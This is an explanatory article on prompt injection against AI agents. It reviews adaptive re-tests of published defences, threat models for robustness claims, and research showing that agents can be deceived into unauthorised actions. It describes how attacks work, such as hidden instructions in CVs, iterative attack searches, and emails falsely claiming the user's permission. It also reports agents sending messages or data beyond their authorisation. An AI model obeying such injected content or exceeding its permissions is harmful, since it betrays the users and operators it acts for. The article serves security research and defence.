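# Why no defence against prompt injection can claim robustness, and what that means for deploying AI agents

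## Prompt injection and what a claim of robustness would mean

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model. The attacker places instructions in something the model reads, and the model then acts against the intent of its user or its operator, the company or person who set the software up. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that can use tools to do things such as send email, browse or run code. A misled agent can take wrong actions as well as write something wrong. Agents also take in a lot of untrusted content, meaning any text or image that someone other than the user or operator could have created.

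### How an agent's prompt comes together

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) explains the problem to security professionals with the simple example of a recruiter's AI assistant. (David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which withholds most of its staff's surnames.) The assistant's operator has written a system prompt, the standing instructions that describe the job and the available tools. The recruiter adds a request to score whether a CV meets the requirements. Ordinary software then fetches the CV, adds its text to the instructions and the request, and sends everything to the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models take in and produce. If the model's output calls for a tool, such as a search of past applications, the software runs the tool, appends the result and prompts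 the model again. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an agent by this loop. Each application the assistant processes adds a document written by a stranger to its prompts.

Suppose one candidate adds an instruction to their CV to approve the application, written in text that a human reader can't see. If the model follows the instruction, it has treated the candidate's data as a command, and the recruiter may notice only a high score.

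Special markers in the prompt label which text comes from the operator, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give tool output the least authority. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label. Models tend to follow them because of training, and no other software enforces them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer the source of a passage from how it sounds, even when the label indicates a different source.

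### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for* to describe attacks like the candidate's. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that when an application retrieves documents, a stranger can attack the model remotely by planting instructions in them, and they demonstrated this on Bing's chatbot of the time.

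NIST defines a direct injection as one in which the attacker is the system's main user, whose text competes with the operator's more trusted instructions. A recruiter who gets the recruiting assistant to ignore the operator's rule against considering age has carried out a direct injection. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party, such as the candidate with the hidden line, and the victim is often the user. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get round the restrictions on what a model will produce. A recruiter who gets the assistant to write malware, against the rules of the model's developer, has jailbroken it.

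Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, has complained that people keep using the term to mean jailbreaking. For Willison (2024), an injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, while a jailbreak targets the safety filters inside the model and needs no such joining. An operator can suspend a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but not the author of a web page containing an injection, who has no account. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks usually concern content that could harm the public, whereas injections target particular users to steal their data or change their files.

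### Why SQL injection had a fix

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old. Programs use the language SQL to give commands to databases. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types, such as a surname, into an SQL command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a surname changes the command, and may be able to read or alter the whole database.

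Parameterised queries remove the flaw. The program gives the database a command with an empty slot and passes the visitor's text separately, as a value for the slot. The database engine never runs that text as a command, whatever it contains, so the protection does not depend on how clever the visitor is.

The fix for SQL injection works only if developers use it. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, SQL injection led to data breaches at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government in the 2010s. As late as March 2024, CISA (2024), the US cyber-defence agency, joined the FBI in urging manufacturers to stop shipping products with the defect, after attackers exploited it in a file-transfer application and affected thousands of organisations. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, FBI release secure by design alert to urge manufacturers*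 reports that the agencies also warned against relying on filters that clean up suspicious input, because these are brittle and attackers can often bypass them.

A language model has no separate slot for data. It calculates which token is likely to come next from all the text so far, including both the operator's instructions and the candidate's CV. David C writes that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". Adding a slot would not be enough, because the CV has to affect the assistant's output. A database can store a surname without letting it affect which command runs, but a score that ignored the CV would be worthless. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) makes the same observation about agents in general, that a useful one lets untrusted content influence what it does. Whether a given influence is proper depends on what the text means and what the user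 wanted, so a rule of grammar cannot decide it.

Developers have tried detecting injections, training models to favour instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, and marking the data more clearly. David C describes all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks it, and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. That judgement is about present designs, but *ASIDE* (2025) tries to build the separation into the model's architecture by representing a token differently depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. The model still learns from examples what to do with the two representations, so whether it ignores a command in the data has to be tested by experiment. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June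 2026 Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, still called the problem unresolved because there is no reliable way to enforce privilege boundaries inside the token sequence.

### The confused deputy

David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the confused deputy, a security fault in which someone tricks a program with more privileges than they have into using its authority on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

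Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

Hardy could not find a faulty line in the compiler's code. The problem was that the compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and no way to specify which authority to use for which file. His remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user who wants debugging output supplies a capability for the file that should receive it, so a user who has no capability for the billing file cannot direct the output there.

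The recruiter's assistant has the same weakness as the compiler. It can use the recruiter's authority to put people forward for interview, but it also reads text from candidates who lack that authority. David C thinks this weakness is harder to fix in the assistant than in the compiler, which engineers could repair. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and, because he does not expect a complete fix, advises operators to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. Hardy's remedy, however, did not require the compiler to get better at recognising bad file names, and later agent designs use the same idea.

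### A robustness claim, stated in full

If no boundary inside the model rules the attack out, a developer who calls an agent robust must mean something about how often attacks succeed. A complete claim has this form:

> For every attacker in class A who stays within budget B, the probability of success against system S is at most e.

A developer might make a claim about a named version of the recruiter's assistant, with named tools and filters. The claim might be that an outsider who knows how the defence works, but controls only the text of CVs and submits at most 100 of them, has no more than a 1% chance of getting even one unqualified candidate recommended. This may be false, but it is specific enough for a critic to test.

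Nasr and colleagues point out that cryptographers define security in the same way, over all attackers who satisfy a stated set of assumptions. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim for an image classifier: 90% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full access to the classifier. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call the statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities a threat model, and argue that without one a defence is either impossible or trivial to refute. A threat model is harder to write for prompt injection because text has no obvious counterpart to the limit on pixel changes. An attacker may choose any wording, so the class A has to describe which channels the attacker controls and what the attacker knows.

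When a developer leaves A unstated, a static benchmark, which uses the same fixed set of known attacks for every system, can be mistaken for a test of robustness. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against injection, describes such a test unusually clearly. The attacker controls the output of one or more tools, cannot touch the system prompt or the user's request, and chooses the attack text independently of the defended model. An adaptive attacker studies the defence first and changes the attack in response, and can succeed far more often. In the experiments behind *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the strongest existing attack succeeded against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases. Testers then developed new attacks for that model on one group of tasks and tried them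 on tasks they had held back, where the best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The model is now old, but Nasr and colleagues later had similar success against most of twelve published defences.

Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but far from sufficient. They also say a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, since a defence that relies on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret. Static benchmarks do make it easy to compare two systems, because both face identical attacks. Comparison is harder with adaptive tests, where each system faces attacks made for it.

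The budget B covers attempts, time, money and computing power. When CAISI's testers repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80%. An attacker who can send email for free has little reason to stop at one message. Nasr and colleagues would not consider a defence computationally hard to break if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could overcome it in a day.

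S is the whole system, including its model, safeguards, tools and permissions. A rate measured on the model alone may be too pessimistic for a product that adds filters, and a rate measured on the product no longer applies once a customer connects it to a new mailbox. *RAISED* assumes that any tool the attacker wants is available, so that no attack fails for lack of one. That is a sensible way to test a model, but it leaves out the protection an operator gets from not supplying the tool.

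"Success" also needs a definition. In one *AgentSecBench* (2026) test, the attacker adds text to a document asking for a random marker, and succeeds if the marker appears in the model's reply. This is easy to score but far from any actual harm. The benchmark tests separately for leaks of private records and misuse of tools. According to its documentation, the overall success rate mixes different results, and the separate figures are the ones relevant to security. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files, and the average of 57% weighted them equally.

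### Counting successes

An attack success rate can be a share of attempts or of scenarios, and the two figures can be very different for the same test. For example, a hypothetical test of the recruiter's assistant might have four scenarios, with ten attempts at each.

| Where the hidden text sits | Successes in ten attempts | First success |
|---|---|---|
| CV | 5 | 2nd attempt |
| Reference letter | 1 | 7th attempt |
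| Portfolio website | 0 | none |
| Email from the candidate | 0 | none |

A developer could truthfully publish any of four success rates from the forty attempts. Six attempts worked, so the rate per attempt is 15%. At least one attempt worked in two of the four scenarios, so the rate per scenario is 50% after ten attempts at each. Success within k attempts, the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first k attempts works, is 25% for k = 5 and 0% for k = 1.

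If every attempt has the same chance p of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 2% chance per attempt becomes 18% over ten attempts and 87% over a hundred. Real attacks seldom follow this formula. If every attempt in CAISI's test had had an independent 57% chance of working, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. The actual success rate after 25 attempts was 80%, which implies that some attacks nearly always worked and others hardly ever did, even when repeated.

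### No successes, a measured rate, a guarantee

Developers and researchers make three kinds of statement about defences that are easily confused. One is "Our tests found no successful attack", which depends on the testers as well as the system. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, and a search that finds nothing may have been too short or in the wrong place. They give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, where a million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. A determined attacker does not choose at random. NIST cautions that evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could find. Larger searches do find more. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over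 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

A measured rate is the attack success rate from one test, with its particular attackers, scenarios and safeguards. It is good evidence for comparing defences. The training method in *SecPO* (2026), for example, held the most successful of three adaptive attacks to 13.3%, against 94.0% for an earlier defence. That is a real improvement, but it does not show that a fourth attack would stay below 13.3%. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) distinguishes measured rates from formal certificates for image classifiers. A certificate makes the stronger claim that no permitted change to an image will alter the answer, so a single counterexample refutes it. A measured rate already allows for some failures, so one new successful attack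 cannot refute it, but the rate also does not show how the system behaves on the cases that are easiest to attack.

For agents, the nearest thing to such a certificate is a guarantee by construction, a property that holds whatever the model outputs because ordinary software enforces it. Dongol proved one with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The proof covers agents in which a trusted planner fixes the steps of the task before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a monitor outside the model allows or refuses each tool call. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. Such an agent leaks only what it would also leak with a model that never obeyed untrusted content. The result holds however susceptible the model is to injection, provided that each injection triggers a single tool call, that when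 the model obeys does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's replies, and that the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing.

The protection would take the email tool away from an assistant that has to email candidates after reading their CVs. Dongol also excludes attacks that make an agent act wrongly without leaking anything. Under those conditions, a recruiter could rely on this monitor to stop an injected call from sending other applicants' details to an attacker, but the hidden line in the CV could still earn its author a high score.

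## Twelve published defences tested again by adaptive attackers

Researchers who propose a defence against prompt injection usually test it themselves, often with attacks that others wrote before the defence existed. Nasr and colleagues, a group of fourteen from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, retested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. They released the results in October 2025 and presented them at USENIX Security in 2026. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but in the new tests the rate was above 90% for most of the twelve defences.

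### The defences

Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks. The other ten target prompt injection, although some of the detectors among them also look for jailbreaks.

Three defences change the prompt. Spotlighting puts markers around trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, so the recruiter's assistant would read the request to score the CV both before and after the CV itself. RPO uses an automated search to find extra wording that blocks a set of known jailbreaks.

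Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) took ordinary exercises, each made up of an instruction and some data, and planted an unrelated instruction in the data. They then trained the model to prefer an answer to the real instruction over an answer to the planted one. When the planted instruction always came at the end, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which was sometimes the user's own request, and it completed 15.5% of the tasks on an agent benchmark. Putting about half of the planted instructions at the start raised this to 84.5%.

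Four defences are detectors: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. A detector is a separate model that classifies text entering or leaving the main model and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Model Armor is proprietary. The other three are small language models that their developers fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks.

Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker presumably does not know. Data Sentinel tells a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the key, Data Sentinel flags the text as containing instructions. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON flags the call, because it probably came from what the tools returned and not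 from the user.

### The attackers

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to learn whether an attacker could break each defence at all, not how much computation that would take. In some tests the attacker could inspect the model's internal workings, and in others it could see only the model's output. An attacker facing a detector also saw the detector's confidence score.

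The automated attacks all followed a cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best candidates and trying again. For eight of the defences, a language model ran this search on 80 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark, with up to 800 attempts at each. AgentDojo simulates an agent's work with email, chat, travel bookings and similar tools, and automatically checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. For RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, the team used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding it more the closer an attempt came to success. Such a model can learn to raise its score without achieving anything, as happened in the work on StruQ, so the team checked all the attacks by hand.

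The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote a text, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read the text, and then revised it. They did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

### What happened to the success rates

AgentDojo's own fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Against MELON, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker had a full description of it.

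The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model on which the team compared most of these defences. The two attack columns give the share of scenarios in which an attack worked.

| Defence | User tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive search, up to 800 attempts | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
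| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

Some of the defences did little even against the fixed attack. Spotlighting lowered the attack's success rate on this model only from 30% to 28%. The 1% figure comes from combining Spotlighting with the model that Chen and colleagues had trained to resist injection. That model had a rate of 5% without Spotlighting.

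Some of the difference between the two attack columns comes from the number of attempts, because the fixed attack used one template while the search could try hundreds of texts. But even against PIGuard, the most resistant defence in the table, half of the successful searches needed no more than 46 attempts.

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the search broke 75% of scenarios. With any one of the seven defences in the table added, the rate was between 47% and 81%. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would raise these rates to the level of the other models, but they did not test this.

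The defences outside the table also failed. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. StruQ failed in every case the team tried. With Data Sentinel in place, the attacker could get a model that was meant to judge the sentiment of texts to sort them into spam and non-spam instead, with over 80% accuracy.

MetaSecAlign's 2% was accurate for a static test. Chen and colleagues measured a fall in attack success from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and they call their work an initial step towards secure agents, not a solution. They also report that the model resists GCG better than its predecessor did. GCG is an adaptive attack that uses the model's internal workings to adjust the attack text one token at a time. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) later found in *Assessing Automated Prompt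 Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that GCG was much weaker than a search run by a language model. On one small model, Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and the language-model search 45.2%. A defence can therefore look strong in an adaptive test because the attack is weak. MetaSecAlign's training did slow the language-model search, which needed a median of 37 attempts against it, compared with 14 against the model it was built from.

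Other teams have found the same gap between static and adaptive results, though not always such a large one. Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues attacked eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* and got past each more than half the time. They used 100 test cases and two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The original attacks succeeded only 9% of the time against the Llama agent with no defence, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against the same agent with a defence. One detector's detection rate fell from 61% to 1% on one agent and 10% on the other.

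*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the highest attack success rate against each defence it tested on Qwen3-4B. These rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had low rates under static attack, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50% of the time. Nasr and colleagues obtained much higher rates against the same three defences. The two studies used different models and attackers, so neither set of rates is a fixed property of the defences.

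### Why a failed attack proves so little

Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with the competition on the 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search broke 20 of them (69%), while the participants together broke all 29.

The results for people and for the search are not directly comparable, because often hundreds of people attempted a scenario, and it counted as broken if any of them succeeded, while the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

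The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that the search can miss working attacks. The search found none in nine scenarios, although all nine were breakable. A developer who had run only the search might have credited the defence for those results.

A robustness claim covers every attacker in a class, so one attacker who succeeds more often than the stated rate refutes it. An attacker who fails rules out only one possible counterexample, and for prompt injection there is no practical way to test all the others. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an empirical evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

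A failed attack is evidence that a defence is robust, but how strong that evidence is depends on how likely the attack was to find a weakness if one existed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that a defence has a serious weakness, and that an attack would find such a weakness half the time. If the attack fails, the developer should lower the 90% to about 82%. If the attack had only a 10% chance of finding the weakness, the estimate should fall only to about 89%.

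*RAISED* applied this reasoning to its own defence. It tried an existing adaptive attack, but none of the attack's attempts came close enough to success to show which were better. The paper left these runs out of its results rather than report a success rate of zero, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". It limited its claim to static attacks.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing a model only with weak attackers can miss attacks that a stronger one finds. The Google DeepMind researchers had teams of AI agents search for attacks on Gemini 4 Argon in 100 synthetic scenarios. Agents running on the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash or Gemini 3.7 Flash found no successful attack within 150 attempts per scenario. Agents running on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13 scenarios within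 150 attempts each, and in 34 within the full budget of 320.

### The precedent in image classifiers

Research on image classifiers had already gone through a similar cycle. An attacker changes an image so slightly that a person sees the same thing, but the classifier gives it a different label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke all ten of the methods they examined for detecting such images, which came from seven papers of the previous year. They showed that an attacker could produce altered images without the properties that these methods relied on, and that supposedly distinguished altered images from natural ones.

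Athalye and colleagues continued this work in 2018 with *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and Tramèr and colleagues followed in 2020 with a paper on adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues cite both as evidence that variants of simple, known attacks regularly break defences published at leading conferences. In their view, language model researchers have forgotten this lesson and now test defences less well than image classifier researchers did a decade ago.

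Some defences for images did hold up. Training a classifier against new attacks, re-optimised as the classifier improved, gave real protection against attacks of the same type, although training it against a fixed set of altered images failed. Researchers also developed certified defences against changes below a set size. Even so, *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness to small image changes as largely unsolved after ten years of work.

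They expect language models to be harder still, partly because text has no counterpart to the limit on pixel changes. The worst case is also harder to find. A program can calculate which small change to an image will do the most damage because pixel values vary almost continuously. Words don't, and the best attacks on language models have often come from people. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence that a language model is robust than it would be for an image classifier, where simple programs find attacks far more effectively than any person can.

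The failures of earlier defences make a reported attack success rate near zero much less persuasive when only the people who built the defence have attacked it. Those failures do not prove that the next defence will fail.

### Objections to the re-test

The attacks took a modest number of attempts, so an attacker would not need unlimited computing power to carry them out. Across all the models and defences in the AgentDojo tests, the median number of attempts before the first success was between 13 and 110, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts.

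Lack of access is a bigger obstacle. The search used the agent's response to each failed attack to improve later attempts. A job applicant who hides a line in a CV learns only whether an interview invitation arrives. Zhan and colleagues went further and gave their attacker full access to the model and the defence, which someone attacking a commercial product would not normally have.

Hofer and colleagues found that attacks developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5. When they developed attacks on GPT-5 directly, at least one of four independent attempts succeeded in 30% of tasks. Access to the target model therefore makes a large difference, but an attacker can often get it by buying the same product.

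The re-test mostly took the defences one at a time, while a real product may use several. It also paired MetaSecAlign with other defences, which gives some idea of what a combination achieves. The search broke every scenario on the original Llama model, with a median of 14 attempts. It broke 61% when PIGuard was added to that model, with a median of 45, and 64% when both PIGuard and MetaSecAlign were used, with a median of 93. Adding MetaSecAlign to PIGuard made successful attacks take more attempts to find, but did not reduce the share of scenarios broken. Nasr and colleagues say that their attacks also got past several detectors used together. Neither result covers a complete commercial product, and developers' own adaptive tests are better suited to examining one.

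The team left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted content, because the attack would be certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The evidence against the twelve defences does not apply to limits that ordinary software enforces. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but a filter in the application's own code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

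The results don't reliably rank the twelve defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test procedure where they could, so the tasks, models and definitions of success vary. The 80% for Data Sentinel measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task, while the 100% for StruQ measures how often the model produced a set phrase. The competition results are even harder to compare, because participants' skill varied widely and some sent the same text repeatedly. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 43.7% with Spotlighting, but Spotlighting may not have made the model easier to attack.

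The competition also shows that a defence can make an attacker's work much harder and still fail. On the one task used to test MELON, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.4% when MELON was added. That reduction would greatly benefit an operator whose attackers give up after one or two attempts, but not one facing hundreds of determined people.

Detectors have a similar practical value. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install. PIGuard reduced the fixed attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to zero. But the agent then completed only 39% of user tasks, down from 74%, because PIGuard blocked so much harmless text. If the recruiter's assistant became that much less useful, its operator would probably loosen the detector's settings, which might raise the 71% success rate of adaptive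 attacks.

### Newer models

The models in the re-test date from 2025, and later ones are harder to attack. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the fixed attacks in the early benchmarks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Attacks collected in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Because those attacks are reused, the low rate is again a static result.

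Kurakin and colleagues also ran a version of their attack against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Google's additional protections switched on, using the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios as Nasr and colleagues. The attack succeeded in 6 scenarios within 25 attempts. The 2025 search had succeeded in half of the scenarios within about 13 attempts against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the difference may come from the different attackers and some from the added protections, but it is large enough to suggest that defences have improved.

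In their main experiment, which was harsher, they switched off all protections outside the model. They also used harmless attack goals, such as recording a set of health readings when the user had asked for a tutoring session, so a model's tendency to refuse dangerous actions did not help it. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66% of scenarios at the full budget, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10%, and each of three recent open-weight models in 1%. These figures measure how well a model ignores instructions in tool output, and they probably overstate the risk of serious harm in a finished product.

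In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested recent models in 21 scenarios. Depending on the model, 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded on the attacker's first turn, and 8.3% to 19.0% succeeded within 15 rounds of adaptation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates, at 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario 60% of attacks succeeded against Claude and 7% against GPT-5.4. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone.

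Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average but see little improvement in the worst case, which fits these results. An operator choosing between two models has good reason to prefer the one with the lower average attack success rate, but an attacker can look for the scenario with the 60% success rate and use only that one.

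## The argument that agents may always be open to deception

Newer models are harder to attack, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) that a fully autonomous agent could reduce attack success rates to zero only by refusing some legitimate requests. An agent often has to judge whether an action is appropriate from claims it can't check, and attackers can make false claims. This problem has little to do with how a language model predicts the next token.

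Most of the defences in the previous section look for instructions hidden in data, or train the model to ignore them. But suppose the recruiter's assistant reads an email that falsely claims the recruiter has already agreed to share a file. The email contains no instruction, so a defence that looks for instructions may not flag it.

### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their argument on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. The theory holds that whether information may pass from one party to another depends on the norms of the setting, rather than on a simple division between private and public information. It describes each flow of information by five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information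 passes, such as consent or confidentiality).

For example, the recruiter's assistant might receive an email asking for a candidate's salary expectations. If the hiring manager sent it, the assistant should reply, because the candidate disclosed the figure so that the company could prepare an offer. If the candidate's current employer sent it, replying would be a serious breach. The two emails could be identical word for word, and both ask for the same type of information about the same person, so the second reply is wrong because of who would receive it.

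The theory suggests three ways to mislead an agent. An attacker can misrepresent the flow, as when the employer poses as the hiring manager or claims to have the recruiter's permission. An attacker can manipulate the norms by arguing that disclosure is acceptable in this case, perhaps because a delay would hurt the candidate. Or an attacker can mix flows by combining a request the agent is allowed to carry out with one it is not. For example, an email might ask the assistant to book an interview room and to tell an outside agency what salary the company is offering. The assistant may then treat permission for the booking as permission for both.

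### The experiments

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested misrepresentation on an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had asked for a task such as summarising the inbox and had not authorised the assistant to send anything. An attacking model, also Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote emails intended to make the assistant send an email, and revised them based on its responses. The attacker had three independent runs at each of 150 scenarios, with up to 15 emails per run, and succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. Emails not revised in this way succeeded in 0.67%.

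Most of the successful emails falsely claimed that the user had given permission. In one case the assistant identified the original email as an injection, but treated the claim in a revised version as the user's own instruction. The best emails also worked on other models without further revision. Of these, 92.6% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4. Plausible lies seem to transfer between models more easily than strings of odd tokens tuned to one model, which often fail on others.

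In the test that produced the 96.7% figure, the attacker knew the assistant's system prompt, which told the assistant to send emails directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first. Any email the assistant sent counted as a success, however harmless. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often a commercial product would do serious damage.

To manipulate the norms, the attacker had to rely on arguments, such as the harm that inaction might cause, without inventing any earlier agreement. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian consider that figure only a rough indication because the attacking model sometimes broke the rules by generating claims that the user had agreed.

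Two further experiments had no attacker. In 300 scenarios, a user gave an agent permission to handle one kind of request from a particular sender, without saying what was excluded, and the sender then asked for something beyond that permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. When the agents had first seen the sender make some legitimate requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The agents still carried out more than 90% of legitimate requests, so the history had not simply made them reluctant to act. An attacker could also exploit such a history by using early exchanges to shape what an agent treats as normal.

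The other experiment tested mixed flows in 100 scenarios, where a colleague's email asked for both an internal task that the user had authorised and a message to an outsider that the user had not approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user also stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The failure matters in practice because users often delegate tasks without spelling out such limits. But one extra sentence largely prevented it, so it is weak evidence that agents will always be open to deception.

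### The dilemma

The case for "always" rests on an argument with five steps:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on its context, including who is asking and what the user has permitted.
2. An agent learns part of that context from untrusted content, and cannot verify all of it before deciding whether to act.
3. An attacker can therefore construct a context in which a forbidden flow looks legitimate.
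4. If the agent permits flows that look like this, the attack succeeds.
5. If the defender tightens the norms so that the agent refuses, the agent also blocks flows that really are legitimate.

The November 2026 version of the paper includes a theorem that covers the last two steps. Suppose the hiring manager emails the recruiter's assistant from a new address to ask for the salary figure. Now suppose instead that the candidate's employer, pretending to be the manager, sends the same email from the same kind of address. Everything the assistant can observe is the same in both cases, including the result of every check it can make.

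Let p be the probability that the assistant sends the figure, given what it observes. It observes the same thing in both cases, so p is the same in both. The assistant leaks the figure to the employer with probability p and refuses the real manager with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. An assistant that always responds to the same observations in the same way will get one of the two cases wrong every time.

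The proof is sound, and it takes only a few lines because it assumes that such a pair of cases exists. The paper's abstract states that an adversary "can always construct" a suitable context, but its appendix says that the theorem does not prove this for every deployment. Step 3 therefore remains a plausibility argument. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian support it by pointing out that attackers can invent unlimited contexts, while each verification method covers only some claims. For instance, a cryptographic signature could show that the hiring manager wrote the email, but not that the recruiter had agreed to share the figure.

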